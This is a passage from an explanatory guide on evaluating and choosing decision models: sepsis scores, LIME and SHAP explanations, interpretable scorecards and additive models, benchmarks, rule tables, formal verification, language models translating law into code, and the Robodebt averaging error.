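The next check is calibration, or how closely the scores match observed rates. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues grouped encounters by score and compared the scores, read as probabilities, with the share of encounters in each group that involved sepsis. The gap averaged about 5 percentage points, which is large when only 2.9% of all encounters involved sepsis. Poor calibration matters less if the hospital uses the score only to trigger an alert at a threshold it has tested locally.

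The hospital should then check the AUC within subgroups, because it can be lower than the overall AUC. Dutta and colleagues found an AUC of 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended without admission. Very few of these patients had sepsis, so the model could easily rank them below the patients who did.

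Each subgroup also needs its own count of missed cases. At Tufts, the model caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 at a threshold of 25, compared with 67% in those over 69, even though its AUC was higher for the younger group (0.87 versus 0.75). The younger group had only 54 cases, so its percentage is uncertain. Wong and colleagues found no sign that the model performed disproportionately badly for any age, sex, racial or ethnic group.

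The fourth check is for distribution shift. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC every week for nearly six months and found no decline. The AUC varied more between departments. For sepsis within eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Missing data can also make scores unusable. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, and at Michigan this left 30% of sepsis cases without a usable score before onset.

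Alerts can change the data used to evaluate the model. Researchers usually count a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, so alerts that prompt those orders can make the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that recorded sepsis rates had stayed about the same since the new version arrived.

Finally, the hospital should compare the model with current practice. A blood lactate test is often an early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before that test, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75, but it did not fall when they used only scores from before cultures or antibiotics. Wong and colleagues found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90 before doctors had taken any of these steps. At the four health systems, the median correct alert came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours ahead of the doctors. The new version can therefore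 alert staff to sepsis they do not yet suspect.

Neither team tested whether patients did better as a result. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite before-and-after comparisons that suggest another sepsis system reduced deaths, although other changes in care could have contributed. Randomised trials give firmer evidence, and researchers have run one on an AI system that reads mammograms. Until there is such evidence for Epic's model, a hospital could reasonably use it to decide which patients a nurse checks first, but could not claim that it saves lives.

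### How LIME and SHAP work

Some organisations add a post-hoc explanation to an opaque model, hoping to get both accuracy and understanding. LIME, a common method, explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of a patient's record, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, making copies closer to the original count more. The weights in this sum are the explanation, so if raising the temperature by one degree in these copies tends to raise the model's score by 6 points, temperature gets a weight of 6.

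SHAP calculates each input's share of a prediction by adding the inputs one at a time. Suppose the average score is 10, and a patient with a fever and low blood pressure scores 30. To isolate the fever's effect, the software keeps the fever, fills in blood pressure from other patients' records and finds an average score of 14. With only the low blood pressure, the average is 16. The credit each input gets depends on which one the software adds first, so SHAP averages the credit over all possible orders.

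| Order | Fever adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 4 | 16 |
| Low blood pressure first | 14 | 6 |
| Average | 9 | 11 |

The averages add up to the full 20 points, but a doctor who sees "fever 9, blood pressure 11" cannot tell that half of the 20 comes from the two signs occurring together. Separately, the signs add only 4 and 6 points.

These figures describe the model, not the patient's illness, so treating them as causes can be dangerous. For example, SHAP might correctly attribute a high score from Epic's 2018 model to an antibiotic order, but stopping the antibiotics to lower the score could kill the patient.

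Explanations can also be unstable or wrong. LIME alters records at random, so two runs on the same patient can give different weights. SHAP can fill in values that describe nearly impossible patients, for whom the model's scores may be meaningless. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) found that reading LIME's results from the obvious place in its standard software can reverse every sign, so that a factor that raises the prediction appears to lower it.

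*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' understanding and make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. They can help engineers, who might use SHAP to notice that a sepsis model relies heavily on antibiotic orders. A hospital that wants to show these explanations to doctors should test whether the doctors then make better decisions.

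### Testing explanations by prediction

Selbæk and Hammer propose that a good explanation should let someone rebuild the model's predictions. For each input, they average the contributions that SHAP or LIME assigns at different values of that input and draw a curve through the averages. To predict a new case, they read one number from each curve and add the numbers up. On real datasets, the SHAP version reproduced about 80% of the variation in the opaque models' predictions, and the LIME version reproduced 54%.

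They also measured how well each predictor ranked the actual outcomes. For an interpretable comparison, they used a spline additive model, which fits one smooth curve per input directly to the outcomes and adds up the curves' values.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Opaque models (average of four types) | 0.917 |
| Spline additive model | 0.900 |
| Predictor built from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Simple weighted sum of the inputs | 0.883 |
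| Predictor built from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results weigh somewhat against Rudin's advice to use interpretable models. Keeping the black box gains an organisation 0.017 in AUC, and the SHAP explanations are nearly as informative about the outcome as the spline model. They add that one cannot tell from the figures whether people can audit or contest a decision.

The results can also support Rudin. The black box is more accurate than the spline model because it uses interactions between inputs, like the extra points for fever and low blood pressure together. The curves built from SHAP leave these interactions out, so they omit what the organisation gained by choosing the opaque model. The spline model's calculation is fully visible. The SHAP curves also average over many cases, so a good score does not show that any one person's explanation is right. The datasets include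 wine quality and spam, so a lender or hospital would need to measure the gap in accuracy on its own cases.

### What European law requires

An organisation in the European Union may have to explain an automated decision however well its model performs. Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes a customer who could not get a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the company had broken EU data protection law by not giving the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the company had to do.

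In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and a complex formula alone does not qualify. The CJEU suggested that telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

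The ruling does not ban opaque models or require companies to publish their algorithms. But an explanation must cover what the company actually did, so a LIME or SHAP account that misdescribes the model would be a poor defence. A statement of how different data would have changed the result is safer because the company can check it directly. Before telling an applicant "You would have passed if your income had been €300 a month higher", it can change the income figure and run the model again.

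## Fitting an interpretable model and measuring its cost in accuracy

A lender with an interpretable model can explain a refusal by showing the applicant the calculation itself. The lender may lose some accuracy, which it can measure by fitting an interpretable model and an opaque one to its own cases and comparing their accuracy. The main types of interpretable model for this work are sparse decision trees, integer scorecards and generalised additive models.

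### Sparse decision trees

A decision tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as "More than three prior offences?", until each case reaches an end point, or leaf, that holds a prediction. Nobody can follow a tree with thousands of leaves, so the builder of a sparse tree makes the computer pay for every leaf. In the form that Rudin gives, the computer looks for the tree f with the lowest value of

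(1/n) Σ 1[f misclassifies case i] + λ × size(f)

The first term is the share of the n past cases that the tree gets wrong. Size(f) is the number of leaves, and λ (lambda) is the extra error the builder will accept to remove one leaf.

Suppose a tree with four leaves gets 10% of cases wrong and a tree with eight leaves gets 8% wrong, and we add a penalty of λ per leaf to each error rate. If λ is 0.01, the totals are 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14 and 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.16, so the smaller tree is the better choice. If λ is 0.004, the totals are 0.116 and 0.112, so the larger tree is.

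Finding the best tree is hard because there are so many possible ones. CART, a standard method from 1984, picks the question that looks best at each step and never revises earlier choices. Rudin warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be just as accurate. Newer programs use mathematical proofs to rule out large groups of candidates without checking each one. One of them, CORELS, found the three arrest rules described earlier in under a minute.

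### Integer scorecards

A scorecard gives whole-number points for a few facts and adds them up. People wrote scorecards by hand long before machine learning, and an algorithm can now choose the points from data. In one version, each bⱼ is the number of points for input j, from −10 to 10, and the computer minimises

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ Σ bⱼxᵢⱼ)) + λ × (number of non-zero bⱼ)

Here xᵢⱼ is person i's value for input j, and yᵢ is 1 if the outcome happened and −1 if it did not. The first term is small when the points favor the correct outcome and grows quickly as they favor the wrong one more strongly. The second term adds λ for each input on the card. A simpler approach is to fit a logistic regression and round its weights, but Rudin reports that this tends to reduce accuracy.

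The following invented scorecard estimates the chance that a patient will be back in hospital within 30 days of going home.

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Another hospital stay in the past six months | 2 |
| Five or more regular medicines | 1 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Follow-up appointment booked | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 2% | 5% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% |

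The risks come from the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − total)). If a woman was in hospital two months ago, takes seven medicines, lives with her daughter and has an appointment booked, she scores 2 + 1 + 0 − 1 = 2, so her estimated risk is 27%. A nurse can add up the score at the bedside, and the patient can point out an error if she actually takes only four medicines.

### Generalised additive models

A scorecard gives the same points for five medicines as for fifteen. A generalised additive model replaces each fixed number of points with a curve:

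log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

The log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of the outcome. β₀ is a starting value, and each f is a curve that gives one input's contribution at each of its values. Suppose a model for rearrest starts at −2.0, and its curves add 1.2 for being 20 years old and 0.3 for two prior offences. The total is −0.5, which converts to a probability of 38%. If the age curve gives −0.6 at 50, a 50-year-old with the same record has a total of −2.3 and a probability of 9%.

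A simple weighted sum changes the log-odds by the same amount for every year of age, so it can only represent the effect of age as a straight line. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that the risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off, which requires a curve.

An explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model that learns its curves from many tiny decision trees. The program cycles through the inputs many times, each time adding a tree that uses one input to make a small correction. It then adds up each input's trees to make one curve. An EBM can also include a few pairs of inputs, such as fever and low blood pressure, and a reviewer can inspect each pair as a coloured grid. Each prediction is a sum, which is easy to review with eight inputs, but few people could keep track of eighty inputs and dozens of pairs, so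 the builder should limit the number of inputs and pairs.

### The Rashomon argument

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman argued that accurate models usually have to be complex. Rudin argues against this by using another of Breiman's observations, that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a small margin of the best:

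R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

F is the range of models considered, L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model, and ε (epsilon) is the margin. If the lowest error is 20% and the margin is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 21% or less.

The argument starts from noise, which is variation in the outcome that the records cannot predict. Suppose 30% of borrowers with identical records default. The best prediction for each is repayment, which is wrong 30% of the time however complex the model is. Flexible models also fit noise in the old data and then do worse on new cases. Analysts therefore restrict themselves to simpler models, and a larger share of these perform about equally well.

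A large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Many curves lie close to any complicated curve, and some of them are smoother, so a set large enough to include all these nearby curves includes a smoother one. This argument holds only if simple models can come close to the complicated ones, and it does not provide a way to find the simple model. Rudin thinks Breiman missed such models partly because the computers of the time could not search for them.

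Rudin also says the argument is weaker in vision and language. A photograph of a chair is always correctly labeled "chair", so there is little noise to limit what a complex model can gain, which is why complex neural networks dominate these fields. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) adds that researchers have still built image models that are much easier to interpret and just as accurate. A hospital may therefore find an equally accurate interpretable model for reading X-rays, but it has less reason to expect one than a court that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record.

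### Rudin's default rule

In 2018 Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Rudin had worked on problems in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance, and had not yet found a high-stakes one that needed a black box.

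The stronger rule has drawbacks. Interpretable models can take more computing time and expert work, and many organisations lack analysts who know how to build them. Companies that sell individual predictions would also lose income if anyone could do the calculation for free. Rudin accepts that applying the rule too broadly could discourage companies from useful work, and suggests paying a lump sum for a model that then becomes public.

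Regulators would also have to define "equally well", since two models can have the same AUC and miss different patients. The weaker rule avoids most of this problem because it only requires the seller to publish a comparison that a careful buyer would want anyway.

### Benchmarks up to 2024

Many comparisons on tabular data (data in rows and columns) support Rudin. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets. After 68,500 runs, they concluded there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. But these results first appeared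 in a September 2024 preprint, before the strongest current models for tabular data existed.

A larger benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), compared interpretable models on 216 datasets. It tested nine methods for predicting quantities and seven for predicting one of two categories, with some methods in both groups. EBMs did best at predicting quantities, closely followed by symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. EBMs also had a slight advantage at predicting categories, but the order of the other methods changed so much between datasets that no measured property of a dataset reliably predicted which method would do best. Most high-stakes forecasts predict one of two categories, so an organisation should try several methods.

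Billa and colleagues also compared ordinary decision trees with trees from GOSDT, a program that searches for the best sparse tree. GOSDT's trees were much smaller and only slightly less accurate, but took about 100 times as long to fit. The benchmark includes no opaque models, so it cannot show how much accuracy an organisation loses by choosing an interpretable one.

### TabArena in 2026

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) does include both kinds. It has 51 datasets, selected from 1,053 candidates, and a leaderboard that developers can add to. The leaders are now tabular foundation models, which are large neural networks trained in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones. A user supplies past cases with their outcomes, and the network predicts new cases without further training.

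*TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard as of October 2026. For the EBM, boosted-tree and weighted-sum rows below, developers tuned each model and then combined versions with different settings.

| Model | Kind | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% |
| LightGBM | Opaque boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% |
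| EBM | Interpretable additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Linear | Simple weighted sum | 988 | 33.8% |

Elo, a rating system from chess, is used here to compare models in pairs by which does better on each dataset. A model that leads another by d points should do better on a share 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of datasets, which is 91% for a lead of 400 points. Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 points, so it should do better than the EBM on about 98% of datasets. LightGBM leads the EBM by 156 points, so it should do better on 71%.

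Improvability measures how much lower the best model's error is than that of the model in question:

(error − best error) / error × 100%

TabArena calculates a model's improvability for each dataset and takes the average. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 − AUC. If an EBM has an AUC of 0.88 and the best model has 0.90, the errors are 0.12 and 0.10, and the EBM's improvability is 0.02 / 0.12, or 17%.

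These results count against the claim that all good methods perform about equally on tabular data. In the first TabArena results, from 2025, the EBM's improvability was only 14.4%. The increase to 20.6% is probably due to better competitors, since improvability compares each model with the best one available. A buyer who relies on comparisons from before 2025 could therefore underestimate how much less accurate an interpretable model now is than the best alternative. The choice of interpretable model also matters, since the weighted sum is much further behind the best model than the EBM is.

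The averages may still overstate the loss in a typical high-stakes decision. Rudin's argument concerns noisy outcomes, and TabArena mixes noisy datasets with more predictable ones. Cheng and colleagues warn that the artificial tables used to train their own foundation model leave out noisy tasks with weak signals, which many real datasets contain. Erickson and colleagues also tested models on the datasets as they found them, so the results leave out any gains from improving the inputs after studying a readable model.

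### Why a gap in rank may not matter

Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, but not by how much. A model with an AUC of 0.901 on every dataset would beat one with an AUC of 0.900 every time and build an enormous rating lead, even though the difference might not affect any patient.

Improvability is more informative, but it doesn't directly show how much the gap matters in practice. Suppose an EBM has an AUC of 0.85 on a hospital's data, and the TabArena average of 20.6% applies there. The best model's error (1 − AUC) would be 0.15 × 0.794 = 0.119, for an AUC of 0.88. Whether that gain matters depends on the decision. If a nurse can call 20 patients a day, the better ranking helps only when it changes which patients are among the 20. In a cancer screening programme with millions of participants, the same gain could mean many more tumours found early.

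### Mistakes that readable models exposed

In the 1990s, American researchers fitted several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it with co-authors in 2015. A neural network was the most accurate model, but a rule-based model fitted to the same data contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The rule arose from confounding, because hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which improved their survival.

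The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, and a hospital that followed it might have sent patients with asthma home. A test on past records would not have revealed the danger, because in those records these patients really did survive more often. The team rejected the neural network, partly because it might contain other such patterns that nobody had found. In 2015 Caruana and co-authors fitted an additive model to the pneumonia data. It was about as accurate as the opaque models they tried, and doctors could see the asthma effect in it and correct it.

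Starting in 2007, Rudin worked on predicting which of New York City's manholes would catch fire or explode. The records included notes typed by dispatchers and cable data from the nineteenth century. On the same version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But power engineers could understand the logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team correct the records and redefine the problem. These changes improved the predictions far more than switching algorithms did.

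Transparency also makes input errors easier to notice. COMPAS, the secret score that American courts use, has a questionnaire usually said to have 137 items. If each item independently has a 1% chance of containing a typing error, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹³⁷, or about 75%. With three inputs, it would be about 3%. Rudin cites evidence that typing errors are common in COMPAS and have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail. A defendant who sees the completed questionnaire can spot an error but can't tell whether it changed the score.

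Rudin reports that the three arrest rules from CORELS, which use only age, sex and prior offences, were about as accurate as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Both leave out how serious the current crime is. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this about COMPAS, but anyone who reads the three rules can see the omission, and a judge can then take the seriousness of the crime into account separately.

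### Measuring the gap in decision costs

To measure how much accuracy it would lose by using an interpretable model, a hospital should first set aside some recent cases for testing. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with simple models, then trying additive ones and more complex ones, and measuring the performance of each. Every model needs settings that let it perform well. Billa and colleagues found that EBMs often beat a rival additive model that had come out ahead in an earlier study, and they attribute the difference to that study's settings, which prevented the EBMs from using pairs of inputs.

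Next, the hospital should convert each model's errors into costs. Suppose it wants nurses to call patients who are likely to be readmitted. A needless call costs $50, and failing to call a patient who will be readmitted costs $500 on average in lost benefit. The $500 figure depends on how well the calls work, so the hospital needs evidence of their effect. The invented results below are for 1,000 test patients, 100 of whom were readmitted, with each model set to the threshold that minimizes its total cost.

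| | Opaque model | Scorecard |
|---|---|---|
| Returning patients missed | 30 | 34 |
| Needless calls | 150 | 160 |
| Cost of missed patients | $15,000 | $17,000 |
| Cost of needless calls | $7,500 | $8,000 |
| Total cost | $22,500 | $25,000 |

The scorecard costs an extra $2.50 per patient, which the hospital can compare with the cost of licensing, checking and explaining the opaque model. The scorecard's four extra missed patients could be due to chance in a test of this size, so the hospital should calculate a confidence interval for the difference or test more patients.

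If the gap in accuracy is large, analysts can help to close it by studying the patients whose outcomes the opaque model predicts correctly and the scorecard does not. If many of them have both heart failure and kidney disease, for example, the analysts can add points for that combination and test the scorecard again. If an important gap remains, the hospital might choose the opaque model, or use the scorecard only for cases it can reliably classify and refer the rest elsewhere.

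### Asking experts to review the model

Before the scorecard goes into use, people who know the work should examine every rule, curve or set of points. Each should be shown with the number of patients it is based on, because a sharp rise in risk at age 97 may reflect only three people. The reviewers should write down what they expect before they see the results, since people can easily invent a reason for almost any curve afterwards.

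When a result surprises the analysts, they need to find out why. If the cause is a coding error, they should correct the data, but a pattern like the one for asthma may reflect past treatment. Deleting asthma from the inputs may not remove the pattern, because a related input, such as inhaler use, can carry it too. The analysts might instead fit the model with asthma included and then set its contribution to zero, or restrict the model to decisions that do not withdraw treatment. They should test the model again after any change. Experts can also be wrong, so whether a curve looks plausible to them does not settle whether it is correct.

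### Causes and safety

Reading a scorecard's points as causes is as risky as reading SHAP's figures that way. On the invented scorecard, an appointment takes off one point, which lowers the predicted risk from 50% to 27% for a patient with 3 points from other facts. Booking appointments for everyone might still not prevent many readmissions, because the patients who already book them may be better organised or have relatives who help, and might have stayed out of hospital anyway. The Rashomon effect is another reason for caution, because a different scorecard could be just as accurate without using appointments.

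A readable model can still be unsafe. Billa and colleagues tested how well different methods predicted values in a range left out of the training data. Decision trees fell in the rankings, even though their rules were easy to follow. Missing records can also make a scorecard inaccurate. If the software treats a missing medication record as no medicines, the patient with seven medicines scores 1 instead of 2, and her estimated risk falls from 27% to 12%.

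## Writing the decision as rules and checking the rules

Some decisions need no forecast. If the law sets the pension age at 67, the pension office needs only a birth date to decide who is old enough. A rule-governed system suits such decisions because law, policy or engineering has already settled the criteria. A model fitted to past cases could only imitate those criteria, along with any mistakes officials made in applying them.

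### When rules fit

Benefit eligibility is a common example of a decision that can be written as rules. Parts of a clinical protocol can be too, such as the requirement that nurses leave at least four hours between doses of paracetamol. On a railway, the interlocking equipment prevents signals from sending two trains onto conflicting routes. It must keep a signal red whenever another train has the route, so it doesn't need to estimate the chance of a collision. In these examples, rules determine the whole decision, but they can also limit what a learned model may do.

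Some rules depend on an unstated forecast. A bank that refuses loans to everyone under 25 is predicting that young borrowers will default. The test is whether the rule would still be right if the forecast were wrong. The bank's rule would make no sense if young borrowers repaid as reliably as older ones. The pension rule doesn't depend on a forecast, since a 67-year-old who turns out to be rich and healthy still qualifies.

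Public agencies often combine settled criteria with unstated predictions. Liu, Raji and colleagues note that an agency without a predictive model would usually prioritize certain categories of people. They cite research on housing vouchers in which the categories served several aims, including helping people with local ties and people with health needs. These categories do not identify who would benefit most from a voucher.

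### A decision table with two faults

Each row of a decision table lists one rule's conditions and decision. Suppose a city pays a heating grant, and its staff write the policy as four rules.

| Rule | Age | Yearly income | Second home? | Decision | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 or over | Under $20,000 | Either | Pay | Section 4(1) |
| 2 | 65 or over | Over $20,000 | Either | Refuse | Section 4(2) |
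| 3 | Under 65 | Any | Either | Refuse | Section 3 |
| 4 | Any | Any | Yes | Refuse | Section 6 |

To check the table, the staff list every combination of conditions. There are two age groups, three kinds of income (under, exactly and over $20,000) and two answers about a second home, which makes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. Six of them concern people under 65, and the city refuses them all. The other six are as follows:

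| Income | Second home? | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $20,000 | No | 1 | Pay |
| Under $20,000 | Yes | 1 and 4 | **Conflict** |
| Exactly $20,000 | No | None | **Gap** |
| Exactly $20,000 | Yes | 4 | Refuse |
| Over $20,000 | No | 2 | Refuse |
| Over $20,000 | Yes | 2 and 4 | Refuse |

A programmer could hide both faults by making the software use the first rule that applies and refuse anyone no rule covers. A 70-year-old with a low income and a second home would then get the grant only because Rule 1 comes before Rule 4. The staff should instead ask the officials responsible for the policy. If the officials answer that the limit is "$20,000 or less" and that section 6 overrides section 4, the staff can change Rule 1 to require an income of $20,000 or less and no second home.

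The same check works for any set of rules. Let Cᵢ(x) be true when case x meets the conditions of rule i, and let dᵢ be that rule's decision.

- **Gap:** a case x for which every Cᵢ(x) is false
- **Conflict:** a case x for which Cᵢ(x) and Cⱼ(x) are both true but dᵢ ≠ dⱼ

Thirty yes-or-no conditions have 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. Analysts can use a program called a solver to search for gaps or conflicts in the rules without listing every combination, and the solver can often prove that none exist.

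Next, the staff test the boundaries with incomes of $19,999, $20,000 and $20,001, and with applicants on the day before their 65th birthday and on the birthday itself. They should also test incomplete records and add a row that sends applicants with no recorded income to a caseworker.

Every row also needs an authority, such as a section of the policy, and the staff should remove any row without one. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) describes a method for turning legal provisions into Python code that a compliance officer can trace back to the law.

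Finally, each change to the rules should have a start date, a second person's approval and a test on old cases. If a new income limit would alter 310 of last year's 9,000 decisions, the staff can check whether they meant to alter those. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a tool that runs a drafted rule on test cases and lists those that newly pass or fail, before a person decides whether to adopt the rule. The city must also keep the old versions of its rules, because someone may appeal next year against a decision made under this year's.

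### What a proof covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a stated property in every possible case, including cases nobody has tested. It requires a precise statement of the property and a precise description, or model, of the system.

Two signals guard a place where two railway tracks cross, and the property to check is that at most one signal is ever green. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, uses a similar property to explain TLA+, a language that describes a system's behaviour as a sequence of states. Suppose both signals start red, they change one at a time, and a signal may turn green only while the other is red. The system can then reach only three states: both red, only the first green, and only the second green. Whenever one signal is green, the other has to stay red, so both can never be green at once, which proves the property.

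The proof depends on the signals changing one at a time. If each signal has its own controller and both controllers check at the same moment, while both signals are red, both signals turn green. The proof is still valid for signals that change one at a time, but it doesn't apply to a railway built with separate controllers that can check simultaneously.

A property can also be too weak. Signals that stay red forever never show two greens, so the railway should also prove that a waiting train eventually gets a green light. A proof about the signals does not protect against a faulty sensor that reports an empty track when a train is standing on it.

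For the heating grant, a proof can show that every applicant gets exactly one decision, but not that $20,000 is a sensible limit, that the staff understood the policy, or that an applicant's recorded income is correct.

### How AI has changed the cost of proofs

Formal verification used to take too much work for most software. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, the core of an operating system. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that the company's language model, Claude, had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Anthropic worked with another company, Theorem, on the project.

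EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks and covered 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into the libraries. Claude proved that these programs would finish without a crash, memory error or failed assertion on any input under 64 MB. The proofs assume a particular processor type, a fixed amount of memory and programs that do one thing at a time, and they do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

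Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that writing proofs is one of the best uses for language models because a separate program checks every step. If a model writes a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

A proof checker cannot check whether the stated property is the right one. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the system. They work for a company that sells verification, but independent evidence supports their argument. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the stated property is only that the answer must be zero or more, a program that always returns 0 passes, even when the list is 5, 3, 7.

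Vempaty and colleagues also tested one existing method with Claude Opus 4.7 on simple coding tasks. The verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 5.3% of those included any formal statement of what the result should be. The team's own method always required such a statement, yet 11.5% of its verified programs on one benchmark and 14.8% on another failed hidden tests.

An agency that buys "formally verified" benefits software should ask which properties the seller has proved. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns that people use the phrase to mean many things. Caseworkers should read the list of properties in plain language, since they are more likely than programmers to notice that one is missing.

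### Language models that turn law into rules

Language models can also write the rules as code, but their mistakes are often hard to see. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests in which a model from January 2024 turned four written rules into programs. Three of the four programs ran without an error message but were wrong. One measured the distance between a satellite and the International Space Station along the Earth's surface, ignoring height.

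A better model can still have a high error rate. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), language models turned legal reasoning problems into code for a solver. Every program Claude wrote ran after any necessary automatic repairs, but 25.5% of the answers were wrong. Such figures go out of date quickly. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) found that larger models were much better than smaller ones at translating tax statutes and cases without expert translations to help them.

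Researchers usually grade these rules against answers from somebody who has read the same law. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, also compared them with records of what happened. Korean law gives benefits to small and medium-sized firms, and firms listed on the stock exchange disclose each year whether they qualify. Bae used 10,901 disclosures from 1,677 firms, wrote one set of rules by hand and had four language models write others. The main model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave these results:

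| Legal text given to the model | Agreement with Bae's rules | Agreement with disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the provisions required | 98.9% | 89.0% |
| Three main provisions, in the right version for the date | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Current law only | 94.5% | 86.3% |
| None | 93.9% | 86.6% |

Given the right provisions, the model wrote rules that disagreed with Bae's in only 1.1% of cases but with the disclosures in 11%. Bae's handwritten rules also disagreed with the disclosures in about 11% of cases, so the model had mostly reproduced Bae's reading of the law, including any errors.

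This does not mean that 11% of the decisions were wrong, because firms can misjudge their own status. Bae examined a sample of 60 disagreements. About 32% pointed to ownership requirements that the handwritten rules left out, and 27% to a grace period that firms may have used before the data began. In this sample, missing facts explained more of the disagreement than misreadings of the law did.

Some of the difficulty came from a provision outside the main text. Korea changed its size limits in 2015 but let firms that had qualified under the old limits keep their status until 31 March 2018. For 2015 to 2017, adding this provision to the handwritten rules raised their agreement with the disclosures from 83–86% to 89–90%. An agency that gives a language model only the main text of a law could miss such a provision.

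The provision can also be read in two ways. Bae found no court or ministry ruling on whether firms still above the new limits could claim a further three years of grace after March 2018. The two readings lead to different results for 189 disclosures, 130 of which fit the reading that allows no further grace. The code cannot run until someone chooses a reading, so the decision table should record who chose it and why.

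### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme was unlawful, even though anyone could work through its rule on paper. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11, and the government adopted it in 2015, beginning with a pilot. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that began in 2022, found that the scheme relied heavily on "income averaging".

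The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the scheme spread the person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights. It then calculated debts from the difference between this average and the income the person had reported while on benefit (ANU Reporter, *income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*).

A simplified example shows the error. Suppose a benefit of $600 a fortnight falls by half of any income above $150. A woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and does not claim the benefit. She then loses her job and claims it for 13 fortnights, earning nothing. Her income for the year is $13,000, an average of $500 a fortnight.

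| For each fortnight on benefit | Correct calculation | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $500 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | ($500 − $150) / 2 = $175 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $425 |
| **Debt over 13 fortnights** | **$0** | **$2,275** |

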